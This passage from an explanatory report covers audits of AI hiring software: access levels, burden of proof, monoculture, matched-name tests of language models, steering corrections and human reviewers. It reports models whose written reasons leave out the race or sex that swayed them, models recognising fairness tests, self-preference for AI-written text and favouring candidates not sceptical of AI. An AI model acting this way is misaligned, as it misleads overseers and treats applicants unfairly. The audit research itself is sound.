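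Outcome data can show a gap among real applicants, which is where a disparate-impact case starts. But the gap may come from differences in qualifications or from a recruiter's decisions rather than from bias in the software. The data may also lack the group labels the auditor needs, such as race. Chien and colleagues describe a case against the insurer Allstate over allegedly discriminatory premiums, in which the company had no data on its customers' race and so could not use it to notify the people affected. Investigators sometimes estimate race from surnames and addresses, which adds uncertainty to every later calculation.

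Black-box access means being able to submit any application and see the result. If two applications are identical except for the name and the software consistently scores them differently, the name is the cause. Black-box access also eases the problem of small numbers, because the auditor can write as many test applications as she likes, even for an employer that receives few real ones. However, as *P2NIA* (2025) points out, the auditor usually doesn't know what the real inputs look like. She might discover that the software penalises career breaks without knowing how many applicants have one. Changing the name also doesn't work for some software. Pymetrics assessed applicants by how they played games, so an auditor would have had to invent ways of playing that differed by race.

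Partial access, such as seeing a model's scores, can make testing faster. Most models calculate a score before they produce a pass or a fail, and the score shows how close an applicant came to passing. Applicants who scored 0.49 and 0.02 may both fail, but the first came much closer. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) simulated an auditor who queries a model about one person at a time and stops when the evidence is strong enough. The models predicted people's incomes, and the permitted gap in positive predictions between men and women was 5 percentage points. For one model with a gap of 9 points, the auditor needed an average of 2,349 queries with decisions alone, 2,157 with probabilities, and 708 with logits, the raw numbers from which a model computes probabilities. For a model with a gap of 17 points, 191 queries were enough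 with decisions alone.

The saving has a drawback, because a gap in average scores is not the same as a gap in selection rates. Software can give one group lower scores on average and still pass the same share of that group as of others. More access also did not consistently help auditors test for equal opportunity, a stricter standard that compares only people who truly merit a positive result. On one of the two data sets, most of those audits ended without a verdict, whatever access the auditor had. This test would be even harder to apply in hiring, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have done well.

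White-box access, which covers the code, the model's learned parameters and its internal activations, can show how the software makes decisions. In a case that Chien and colleagues list, the EEOC alleged that the tutoring company iTutor used software that automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60. An auditor who could read such a rule would not need statistics to find the discrimination. A trained model contains no such line of code, but an auditor can check whether a trait like race is recoverable from its internal activations. If race can't be recovered, that is good evidence that the model does not use it. Finding that race is recoverable tells the auditor much less, because a model can contain information that does not affect its decisions.

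Documents are the best evidence of what a vendor knew. They also help show whether a less discriminatory alternative was available, which can decide a US case. Chien and colleagues explain that many different models can be equally accurate on the same data while producing different gaps between groups, so a fairer model that works just as well may exist. Finding one usually means training other models on the same data, as Li and colleagues did with their exploring model, and there is no efficient way to search for one. Bommasani and colleagues had millions of scores from pymetrics but could not say whether it had a fairer option, because they had not seen how it developed its models.

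The documents an auditor reads come from the company under audit, and *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) warns that they may be incomplete or may not match what the system does. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) still favour having the company run the tests and the auditor check the evidence, as happens in financial auditing. They argue that this is more efficient and that auditors who do their own testing may struggle to judge it impartially, but they acknowledge that direct testing guards better against rubber-stamping. They work for BABL AI, a firm that carries out such audits. Their method seems reasonable if the auditor repeats some of the tests herself, because otherwise she is mostly checking paperwork.

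### Is black-box access enough?

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should get at least black-box access. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that they need more. Both can be right, because the minimum access auditors should get may not be enough for a rigorous audit.

Cen and Alur mainly argue that only the finished model provides firm evidence of how the software behaves. The same training data, training method or design can produce many models that differ in accuracy and fairness, so an auditor who has seen only these can spot warning signs but can't say how the software will treat an applicant. Black-box testing is like crash-testing a car, while access to the model's learned numbers would let the auditor inspect every part as well. But black-box tests expose fewer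 secrets, they can cover situations that haven't arisen yet, and the same test works on software from different vendors. Cen and Alur accept that these tests cannot reveal what developers intended.

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors miss too much when they can only test a system's inputs and outputs. They miss rare failures because there are far too many possible inputs to try. They can't examine the system's parts separately, so they can't tell, for instance, whether a problem lies in the model or in a filter around it. They also learn little about how to fix the problems they find. While lobbying on the AI Act in 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as input-output auditing. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

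Many of their examples involve general-purpose AI, where an auditor might be looking for a dangerous ability that the developer has tried to suppress. Software that only grades job applications can do fewer unexpected things. But their objection about separate parts applies to hiring too, because a rejection may come from the employer's own filter, the vendor's model or a recruiter.

The papers' real disagreement is over whether an auditor can trust the outputs she receives. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters under audit could hide their real preferences. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the system's answers to those tests without fixing the underlying flaw.

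More recent work supports both sides, on different questions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained thousands of small models and simulated audits with varying amounts of access, data and computing power. Data mattered most for estimating the gap between two groups. When the auditor had enough computing power, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while seeing the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

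They also simulated a dishonest developer who answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers could not detect this, however many examples she had. Given one honest and one manipulated answer, she picked the manipulated one half the time, the same as guessing. Seeing all of the model's internal layers raised this to roughly 69% on average, which is still poor. The weakness is real, but the models had only five inputs each, so the figures are a poor guide to commercial screening software.

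In hiring, an easier safeguard may be for an auditor with both outcome data and black-box access to resubmit a random selection of past applications and check that the software returns the same scores as before. Any differences would need explaining unless the vendor had updated the model. Outcome data combined with black-box access is probably more useful than white-box access alone, at least for finding out whether there is a gap and whether the software causes it.

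### Who has to prove what

Even with good access, the evidence will sometimes be too weak to settle the matter, and the outcome then depends on what the auditor assumed at the start. Cen and Alur make this explicit by treating an audit as a hypothesis test. Let g be the gap between two groups minus the largest gap the rules allow, so that the software complies if g ≤ 0. The auditor begins with a null hypothesis, which she gives up only if the evidence against it is strong. It works like a legal presumption, and there are two to choose from:

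- *Presumption of compliance:* the null hypothesis is g ≤ 0, and the auditor must show that the gap is too big.
- *Presumption of non-compliance:* the null hypothesis is g > 0, and the company must show that the gap is small enough.

The small employer discussed earlier passed 18 of 60 younger applicants and 8 of 40 older ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. With so few applicants, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 27 points in favour of younger applicants to 7 points in favour of older ones. If the rules allowed a gap of 5 points, this employer would pass under the first presumption and fail under the second.

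The choice of null hypothesis also affects how much data companies disclose. If auditors presume compliance, a company does best by disclosing as little data as it can, because a small sample rarely proves a violation. Cen and Alur see this incentive in New York City's audit law, which calls for statistical significance without saying which hypothesis to test. A statistically significant result can only be evidence against the null hypothesis, so an auditor who presumes that software complies can never obtain a significant finding that it does.

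Reversing the presumption would encourage disclosure, but it would be very hard on small employers. An employer whose software passes exactly 10% of both groups would need about 3,900 applicants in each to prove, at the same significance level and power as before, that the gap is under 2 points. Few employers could meet that standard. A vendor with millions of applications could meet it easily, so the case for making companies prove their innocence is much stronger for vendors than for their customers.

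### Secrets, privacy and cost

The people with the most access tend to be the least independent. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), a company's own staff may see everything, while outside researchers are often limited to black-box testing. Companies usually cite trade secrets as their reason for limiting access, and the concern is legitimate. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial system, and the more an auditor sees, the closer she comes to being able to rebuild it.

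Casper and colleagues argue that other industries have solved the problem of protecting trade secrets during an audit. A vendor could keep the model on its own servers and run the auditor's tests for her, perhaps after she has developed them on a mock version. Or she could work in a secure room at the vendor's offices, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities. Confidentiality agreements and conflict-of-interest rules already bind financial auditors, who also handle confidential information. Employees who leave for a competitor may pose a bigger risk to a vendor's secrets than auditors do.

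Applicants' privacy is a separate concern, and it calls for more caution with outcome data than with a model's code. Outcome data reveals a great deal about people, including their race and their failed job applications, but little about how a model works. Code mainly reveals how the model works. The pymetrics study shows that a vendor can share outcome data with some protection for both applicants' privacy and company information. The researchers received an identifying number for each applicant but no names, and they signed a confidentiality agreement covering company information. The vendor could not edit or veto their findings.

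The work involved is less of an obstacle than it looks. Counting selection rates takes little effort once the records exist, and one reader can review a sample of 1,000 applications in two weeks. White-box work needs specialists, and their methods are still immature. In another of Goyal and colleagues' simulations, detectors that used language models' internals were almost perfect at identifying the kind of lie they had been trained on but did much worse on new kinds, and more access sometimes made them worse still. It seems sensible to start with outcome data and black-box tests, and to ask for internals and documents when those tests or data show something that needs explaining.

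### Rejected everywhere

An auditor who examines one employer at a time cannot see whether different employers are all rejecting the same people. If ten companies use software from the same vendor, all ten may reject an applicant because the software scored that person badly. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture.

Sharing a ranking can harm employers too. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, modelled firms that take turns to hire the best remaining candidate, using either a ranking from a common vendor or their own less accurate judgement. Each firm may prefer the more accurate ranking, but if they all use it, they can end up with weaker hires than if each had judged independently, because no firm corrects the ranking's mistakes.

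The relevant measure for applicants, from *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), is the share of people whom every employer rejects divided by the share expected if the decisions were independent. If two employers each reject half of the same applicants, independent decisions would leave 25% rejected by both. If the real figure is 40%, the measure is 40 ÷ 25, or 1.6. In the paper's experiments on standard data sets, models trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often than expected by chance. Building on the same large pre-trained model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it, so two vendors that use the same language model will not necessarily reject the same applicants.

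Bommasani and colleagues used the pymetrics data to look for this among real applicants. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from the software, as did 4% of those who applied to ten. On average, the software declined to recommend 41.8% of applications. If those decisions had been independent and every position equally strict, about 3% of people would have received no recommendation from four applications, and about one in 6,000 would have received none from ten.

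Part of the explanation is that employers shared 42 of the models, so someone who applied to two employers with the same model would get the same score twice. More often, the models differed but relied on the same gameplay, because applicants could take the tests only once every 330 days. One poor performance could therefore affect their applications for most of a year.

Still, repeated rejection is not necessarily a mistake. Some people are weaker candidates for most jobs, and careful human readers would reject them repeatedly too. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They compare their results with those for the fictitious applications that Kline and colleagues sent to large employers, where rejections were distributed almost exactly as independent decisions would predict. But Kline and colleagues designed those applications to be about equally appealing,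 which removed the main reason different recruiters would agree. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the pattern is peculiar to software.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) raises a more basic objection. If firms have a fixed number of jobs to fill and each in turn hires the best candidate left, a shared ranking changes who ends up without a job but not how many people do. The paper acknowledges that this argument fails when every firm rejects anyone below a fixed score. That is close to how pymetrics worked, since its models recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The objection is stronger for software that ranks applicants and leaves the employer to choose from the top, but even then it matters who loses out. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) recounts Creel and Hellman's argument that excluding the same people everywhere is unfair to them even if the software is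 accurate overall.

These applicants weren't shut out completely, either. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen people through 495 of its models, and even the least successful person got a recommendation from 52 of them. But people don't apply to hundreds of jobs in every field. When the researchers limited the simulation to jobs that similar applicants had sought, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of getting no recommendation below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

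None of the 156 employers could have discovered this from its own records. The analysis needed data that tracked the same person across employers, which the reports US companies file with the EEOC can't supply because they contain only anonymous totals of employees. Often only a vendor could provide such data, though who controls it can be disputed. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same.

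## Experiments that send matched applications to screening models

Auditors can test the language models behind the newest screening software without vendors' help, because the models' developers sell access to anyone. Researchers run matched-application tests, submitting applications that are identical except for a signal of race, sex or another trait. The method comes from studies of human employers, such as the one by Kline and colleagues, but models respond in seconds and testing them doesn't require recruiters to review invented applicants.

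### How a matched test works

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports a large and fairly typical test. The researchers wrote four pairs of fictitious applicants for each of 6,006 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They submitted every applicant separately to each of fourteen models, with instructions to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to a phone interview. They set the models' randomness to zero so that repeating a question should give the same answer.

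Only the pairs that got two different answers provide evidence of a gap. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points, about the same as Kline and colleagues found among large employers. To rule out luck, the researchers used McNemar's test:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

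where b and c are the two counts. If names made no difference, the result would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. Here it is 186. Since nothing else differed within a pair, the names caused the gap, although a name can suggest social class as well as race.

Other researchers ask for a score or a salary, or have the model rank several applicants side by side.

### The first results

Bloomberg's *2024 openai gpt hiring racial discrimination* (2024) provides the code and data from one of the first widely reported tests. Bloomberg reporters used voter records and the census to find names distinctive of particular groups. They put hundreds of these names on eight nearly identical résumés and had GPT-3.5 rank the résumés thousands of times for four jobs. An unbiased model would have ranked each résumé first about one time in eight.

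When Bloomberg tested how OpenAI's GPT ranked resumes for a financial analyst job, names distinctive of Black Americans were the least likely to come first, The Business of Fashion reports. FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's conclusion that the gaps were large enough to fail the usual benchmarks for job discrimination. Lerner, who writes for a recruiting company and so has an interest in the matter, disputed the statistics in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis* and argued that ChatGPT's real problem is that it is bad at recruiting. The later result for GPT-3.5 from Gao and colleagues makes it harder to dismiss Bloomberg's finding as chance.

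Also in 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Software can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the job description. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reports that all three models showed racial and gender bias. Wilson and Caliskan found that the models favoured white-associated names in 85% of comparisons and female-associated names in only 11%, and that Black men did worst. These percentages count how often a group came out ahead, so they don't show how large its advantage was.

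### The gap reverses, or disappears

In the test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was the only model that favoured white applicants. The 13 models released since 2024 either showed no clear racial gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3.0 points. Most also favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. These five models illustrate the range:

| Model | Gap by race | Gap by sex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.1 points for white applicants | 1.9 points for men |
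| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.0 for Black applicants | 2.1 for women |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.7 for Black applicants | 0.2 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.4 for Black applicants | none detected |
| GPT-5.4 mini | none detected | none detected |

A gap of three percentage points matters more when the software passes fewer applicants. If it passes 50% of one group and 47% of the other, the impact ratio is 0.94. If it passes 10% and 7%, the ratio is 0.70. A gap in favour of Black or female applicants is still discrimination, and a rejected white man could sue over it.

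Other tests have found gaps in the same direction. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that some models favoured Black and female candidates for software engineering jobs. The models also had trouble treating equally qualified candidates as equal, which is a problem whatever the candidates' race or sex.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) provides the best evidence that the gap has largely gone. The researchers gave 12 applicant profiles 40 different names and submitted them to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They did the same for loans and medical triage. The models scored applicants from 1 to 5, gave yes-or-no decisions or ranked four people at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In the yes-or-no hiring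 test, the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and the gap was 0.2 percentage points.

Vohra and Ravikiran also show that a test's design can easily mislead. When they asked a model to rank four copies of one application under different names, it always ranked them as tied. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also tied copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a racial preference. The researchers got useful rankings only when they mixed stronger and weaker applications, and the models then rarely identified the request as a test. Being listed first helped an applicant at least as much as belonging to any racial group did.

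Their result is also limited because the researchers used only twelve profiles and did not check whether the models associated each name with the intended race. A model that doesn't make this association will look fair even if it is biased.

The strongest contrary evidence concerns pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés. They asked five mostly older models to estimate a salary for each version, once when told to act as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior one. The male versions got estimates that were 1.0% to 2.8% higher on average in all ten combinations of model and role. With GPT-4o mini as the ordinary recruiter, the difference was $899.

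However, the male and female versions also differed in wording. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic", because people often describe men and women that way. When Keita and colleagues gave both sexes the same wording, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models for the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four for the senior one. Part of the gap therefore comes from how applicants describe themselves, which a test that changes only names would miss. These results don't contradict the finding that newer models favour women for interviews, since a model could select more women and still estimate lower pay for them.

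### What happens when the prompt describes a real company

The text of the instructions, or prompt, can create a gap where there was none. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with a simple test in which models screened real résumés from information technology workers. The résumés stayed the same while names and pronouns signalled a Black or white man or woman. Each prompt contained one of four warnings against discrimination, one of which explicitly ruled out favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as penalising them. (Marks works at Anthropic, which makes Claude, one of the models they tested.)

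In the simple test, the warnings kept racial gaps below 2 points in all four models with publicly available weights. Then the researchers added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and a description of its culture copied from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three leading commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no.

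The gap disappeared when the researchers asked those commercial models to explain their reasoning first, but it came back when the prompt also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For this test the researchers used an older Claude model, because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. The largest gaps reached about 12 points, averaged over the four warnings, and they always favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

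Karvonen and Marks removed all language praising diversity, such as that on Meta's careers page, and the gap stayed about the same size. This suggests that such language does not explain the gap's direction. In the discussion under *Race and gender bias as an example of unfaithful chain of thought*, a post about the paper, people suggested other explanations. Developers may have overcorrected when training their models against the expected bias, or a model given Meta's name may imitate how it predicts Meta would hire. Nobody in the discussion had tested either idea.

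These findings are compatible with the null result from Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested newer models but used short prompts without company descriptions. Researchers would need to test the newer models with the longer prompts to find out whether the problem has gone away.

In the same discussion, one of the paper's authors acknowledged that even the more realistic prompts contained almost no description of the job. The researchers wanted to judge all the résumés with the same prompt, and many would not have suited any one specific vacancy. If the prompt included a detailed list of requirements, a name might have less influence on the decision. The study also covered only one field of work, two races and two sexes.

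### The written reasons leave it out

An employer may not be able to detect discrimination by reading a model's explanations. Karvonen and Marks searched the explanations for any mention of race or sex, both by keyword and with another language model, and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a set-up where it accepted Black and female applicants 10 to 11 points more often. For 63 résumés, the decision changed when the applicant's apparent race or sex did, but none of the explanations mentioned either.

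One of these résumés listed about 20 years of experience in military and government IT. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview on the grounds that the skills were transferable. When the name was Todd Baker, it rejected him on the grounds that the mostly military experience and dated format might not put him in the top tier. Both explanations sound reasonable, and a recruiter who read only one would have no reason to be suspicious.

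In that set-up, Claude accepted about 39% of applicants, so a gap of 10 to 11 points means selection rates of roughly 44% and 34%, and an impact ratio of about 0.76. An auditor could find the gap by counting who passed, but not by reading the explanations, even though they look like much richer evidence.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for factors that change a model's decision without appearing in its explanation. One language model reads some applications and suggests factors that might matter, such as sex, writing style or a foreign language. The software creates two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without, and compares the decisions. It counts a factor as undisclosed if it appears in the explanations in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

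On the same type of hiring task, five of seven models had an undisclosed preference for women, and five had one for applicants with Black-associated names. Most of these gaps were 3 to 5 points. One model also favoured Spanish speakers for a software job that did not ask for Spanish. An auditor working from a fixed list of protected groups would probably not have checked for that.

Models differ in how much their outputs reveal. Outputs from Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' apparent race, sometimes adding that it was irrelevant. This makes the model's decisions easier to monitor, but an employer can't assume that race had no effect just because the output says it was ignored.

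These findings are relevant to products like Workday's updated Spotlight feature, which writes an explanation for each grade. The explanation may reveal a factual mistake, but it is poor evidence that the applicant's name did not affect the grade. None of these researchers tested Spotlight, and a model that has to check one qualification at a time may have less room for bias than one that makes an overall judgement.

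### Looking inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gap from inside the four open models. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers used a separate set of invented scenarios to find out how these numbers change with race and sex, and then cancelled the change:

1. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. After scaling, this gives a direction u that tracks race, and another that tracks sex.
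2. They measured how far along u each group lies on average and took the halfway point, b.
3. While the model processed a résumé, they moved every activation v to the halfway point:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is how far v lies along the direction. Suppose the average is 4 for white applicants and −2 for Black applicants, so b is 1. Activations at 4 and −2 both move to 1, and everything unrelated to that direction stays the same. The name is still in the model's input, but the model is much less able to treat one group differently.

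This worked far better than the written warnings. With the same company details in the prompt, the gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5.

The correction derived from the unrelated scenarios also worked when race was signalled by something other than a name. The researchers removed the names and added membership of a college alumni network, using two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two mostly white universities, Georgetown and Emory. The models favoured people from the Black colleges until the researchers applied the correction. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race and not just to the colleges' reputations, which would have been hard to establish with black-box tests.

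The correction also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. A bigger concern for employers is that Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0% in the test with company details. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the removal of bias, which can't explain all of this increase. If half the applicants are at a 12-point disadvantage, bringing them level with the rest raises the average by only 6 points. The correction seems to have made this model more lenient in general.

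In hiring, white-box access mainly helped the researchers explain and remedy the gap, which they had already found by comparing inputs and outputs. They also explored whether a model's internals could reveal in advance that it would become biased in realistic conditions. Early results were promising, but they had too few models and too many ways of analysing them to draw a conclusion.

Better evidence for detection comes from outside hiring. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, removed explicit signs of race or sex from the input and then increased or decreased the model's corresponding internal signal. In simulated court cases, credit scores, college admissions and medical diagnoses, this often revealed a strong dependence on race or sex where ordinary black-box tests had found little. However, a different kind of black-box test supported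 these results, so an auditor who tried other black-box tests might have found the problem without looking inside the model.

Vendors may face the same obstacle as auditors. A vendor that rents a model from OpenAI or Google over the internet can't normally see or edit the model's activations. It would have to either persuade the developer to make the correction or switch to a model it can run itself.

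### A preference for AI-written applications

Audits by race and sex do not test for bias based on which writing tool an applicant used. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before chatbots became common. They had each of several language models write a new opening summary for each résumé from the rest of its contents, then choose between its own summary and the original.

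After adjusting for measurable differences in writing quality, Xu and colleagues report a self-preference of 67% to 82% for the larger models. The figure is the gap between two probabilities, so 82% means that the model picks its own version 91% of the time and the human's 9%. The models tended to choose their own summaries even when human judges preferred the originals, although only three people judged each type of comparison.

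To see how this could affect applicants, the researchers simulated shortlists for 24 occupations. Each shortlist had four interview places for five human-written résumés and their five AI-written counterparts. The AI-written résumés were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest advantages in fields such as sales and accounting.

Telling GPT-4o to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text reduced its self-preference from 82% to 61%. Combining its vote with those of two much smaller models reduced it to 30%. Small models may be worse at recognising good applicants, however, so an employer should check how the combined vote affects accuracy.

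The effect in real hiring is probably smaller, because the models chose between summaries without seeing the rest of the résumé. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic situation in which every applicant used AI to write a cover letter. Eleven models wrote letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the applications out of 10. The largest average advantage for any writing model was 0.45 points when the scoring models received only the letters, and 0.12 points when they also received the CVs.

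The choice of model can still matter near the cut-off. The researchers gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters from one model and the 25 weaker ones letters from another. In the worst combination, the choice of model pushed an average of 1.8 of the stronger candidates out of the top 25. Random variation in scores and ordinary differences between letters displaced about two even when everyone used the same model. The candidates displaced by the choice of model had letters from a small, free model that can run on a laptop, so the risk may fall on people who can't afford a better one.

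Employers can't easily detect this preference, because they don't know which tool an applicant used. It also might not appear as a gap between protected groups. Models have other such preferences too. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested preferred candidates who did not sound sceptical of AI to otherwise matching candidates who did. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, found that wording and layout changed decisions even when the evidence of competence stayed the same. Both effects can lead to wrongful rejections that would not show up in an impact ratio.

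### From a model to a vendor's product

A good matched test shows that a name or some other detail caused a particular model to change its answer, but not that a product built on that model treats real applicants the same way. The vendor adds its own prompt, the employer adds requirements and filters, and a recruiter decides how far down the list to read. Karvonen and Marks got gaps of nearly zero and of more than 10 points from the same model by changing the prompt, so testing a model without the vendor's prompt could badly overstate or understate the problem. An update to the model could also change the result.

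Changing only the name also misses bias that works through other details. Suppose software deducts points for a two-year career break, and more women than men have taken one. If an auditor submits a résumé with such a break twice, once under the name Emily and once under Ryan, both versions lose the same number of points and the software looks fair. The auditor can test career breaks or postcodes separately, but would still need outcome data to tell which groups the software disadvantages.

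The same problem affects products that hide names. Dayforce removes them before grading, so swapping names should not change its grades, whether or not the grades are fair. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a medical study that reviews earlier work on hiring, also cites evidence from nine open models that a résumé's prose can still reveal demographic identity after identifying details are removed.

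Outsiders can rarely run these tests on the commercial product. They would normally need an employer's account to submit applications directly and read the scores, and a vendor has no obligation to sell them one. They could instead apply for real vacancies under invented names, but job sites often require an account for each applicant, and their terms commonly forbid false information. Hundreds of similar applications might also trigger fraud checks.

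Even if the applications got through, the tester would usually see only an invitation, a rejection or no reply. Two applicants with very different scores might get the same rejection email, and if only one got an interview, the software might not be the reason.

An employer that already uses the software is much better placed to run this kind of test. If its contract with the vendor allows, it could create a test vacancy, submit matched applications with its usual settings and compare the labels the software assigns. This would test the product the employer uses, without needing access to the model's internals or risking misleading a real recruiter.

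## Experiments on people who review an AI's recommendations

When tests show that screening software favours one group, an employer can reply that a person makes the final decision. How much this protects applicants depends on what that person does with the software's recommendation. A reviewer who nearly always accepts it changes little, while one who often overrules it may replace the software's mistakes with her own. There is good evidence that both happen.

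### How closely people follow biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) analysed choices by 528 people in the United States, recruited through the survey site Prolific rather than from among professional recruiters. Each participant read a short job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. All four had men's names and similarly strong work histories. The fifth lacked the qualifications and was included to check that participants were paying attention. Participants could not split three picks evenly between the two pairs, so each choice showed which race they had favoured.

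Participants did this four times, first without AI and then with three sets of recommendations that the researchers had made up. One set was even-handed. A moderately biased set copied the preferences of three real embedding models, or reversed them. A severely biased set recommended both applicants of one race and neither of the other. These are the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager:

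| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white applicants | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 49% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias for white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias for white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white applicants | 0% | 9% |

Participants matched the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. The pattern for low-paid jobs was similar.

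However, the four qualified applicants were about equally good, so following the recommendation was a reasonable way to break the tie. The experiment shows that people won't correct a bias between similar applicants, but not that they would let software reject a clearly better one. It is hard to see how they could correct such a bias, because someone who looks at one list of five people can't detect a pattern that only emerges over hundreds of lists.

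Wilson and colleagues also dropped 345 of 2,300 trials because the participant had picked the unqualified applicant, and another 429 because of an error in the recommendations.

Taking an implicit association test before reading the résumés may have helped. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily someone links a race with high or low status. Participants who took it first chose against the stereotype about 13% more often, but this is weak evidence because none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test also seems to have shifted participants' choices generally, without making them respond less to the AI.

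Scepticism about the AI helped only sometimes. Among participants who called the recommendations unimportant, severe bias that matched the stereotype changed choices by about 4 percentage points on average, but severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49. People may guard only against the bias they expect. Several recent language models favour Black and female applicants, so reviewers may be watching for the wrong bias.

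### Professionals who knew about the bias

Experienced staff might do better, especially with a warning. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The human-resources staff chose whom to "hire" from 12 pairs of volunteers, and earned more if the person they hired had got more sums right in an earlier five-minute addition task. The bankers made similar decisions about loans.

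About a third of the professionals got no AI advice. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored sex and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the "generic" group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate. Advice from both models came with a breakdown of how each characteristic had affected it.

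The professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. They may have had a financial reason to, since the discriminatory model, a generic hiring model, was more accurate on the researchers' data (91% against 85%). In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI. Warning reviewers is not much use if they don't know how to respond and may lose money by acting on the warning.

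The fair model reduced bias by sex but not by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and they could still act on these preferences by overruling the model.

These professionals seem to have deferred to the AI less than the participants in the American experiment did. An early account of the project, the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision making* (2024), reports that they "largely ignored AI advice". This may be because the applicants differed in education, income and interview score, which gave the professionals other information to judge them by. The professionals had also stated their own preferences before seeing any applicants, which may have encouraged them to stick to them.

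### Managers who overruled a useful test

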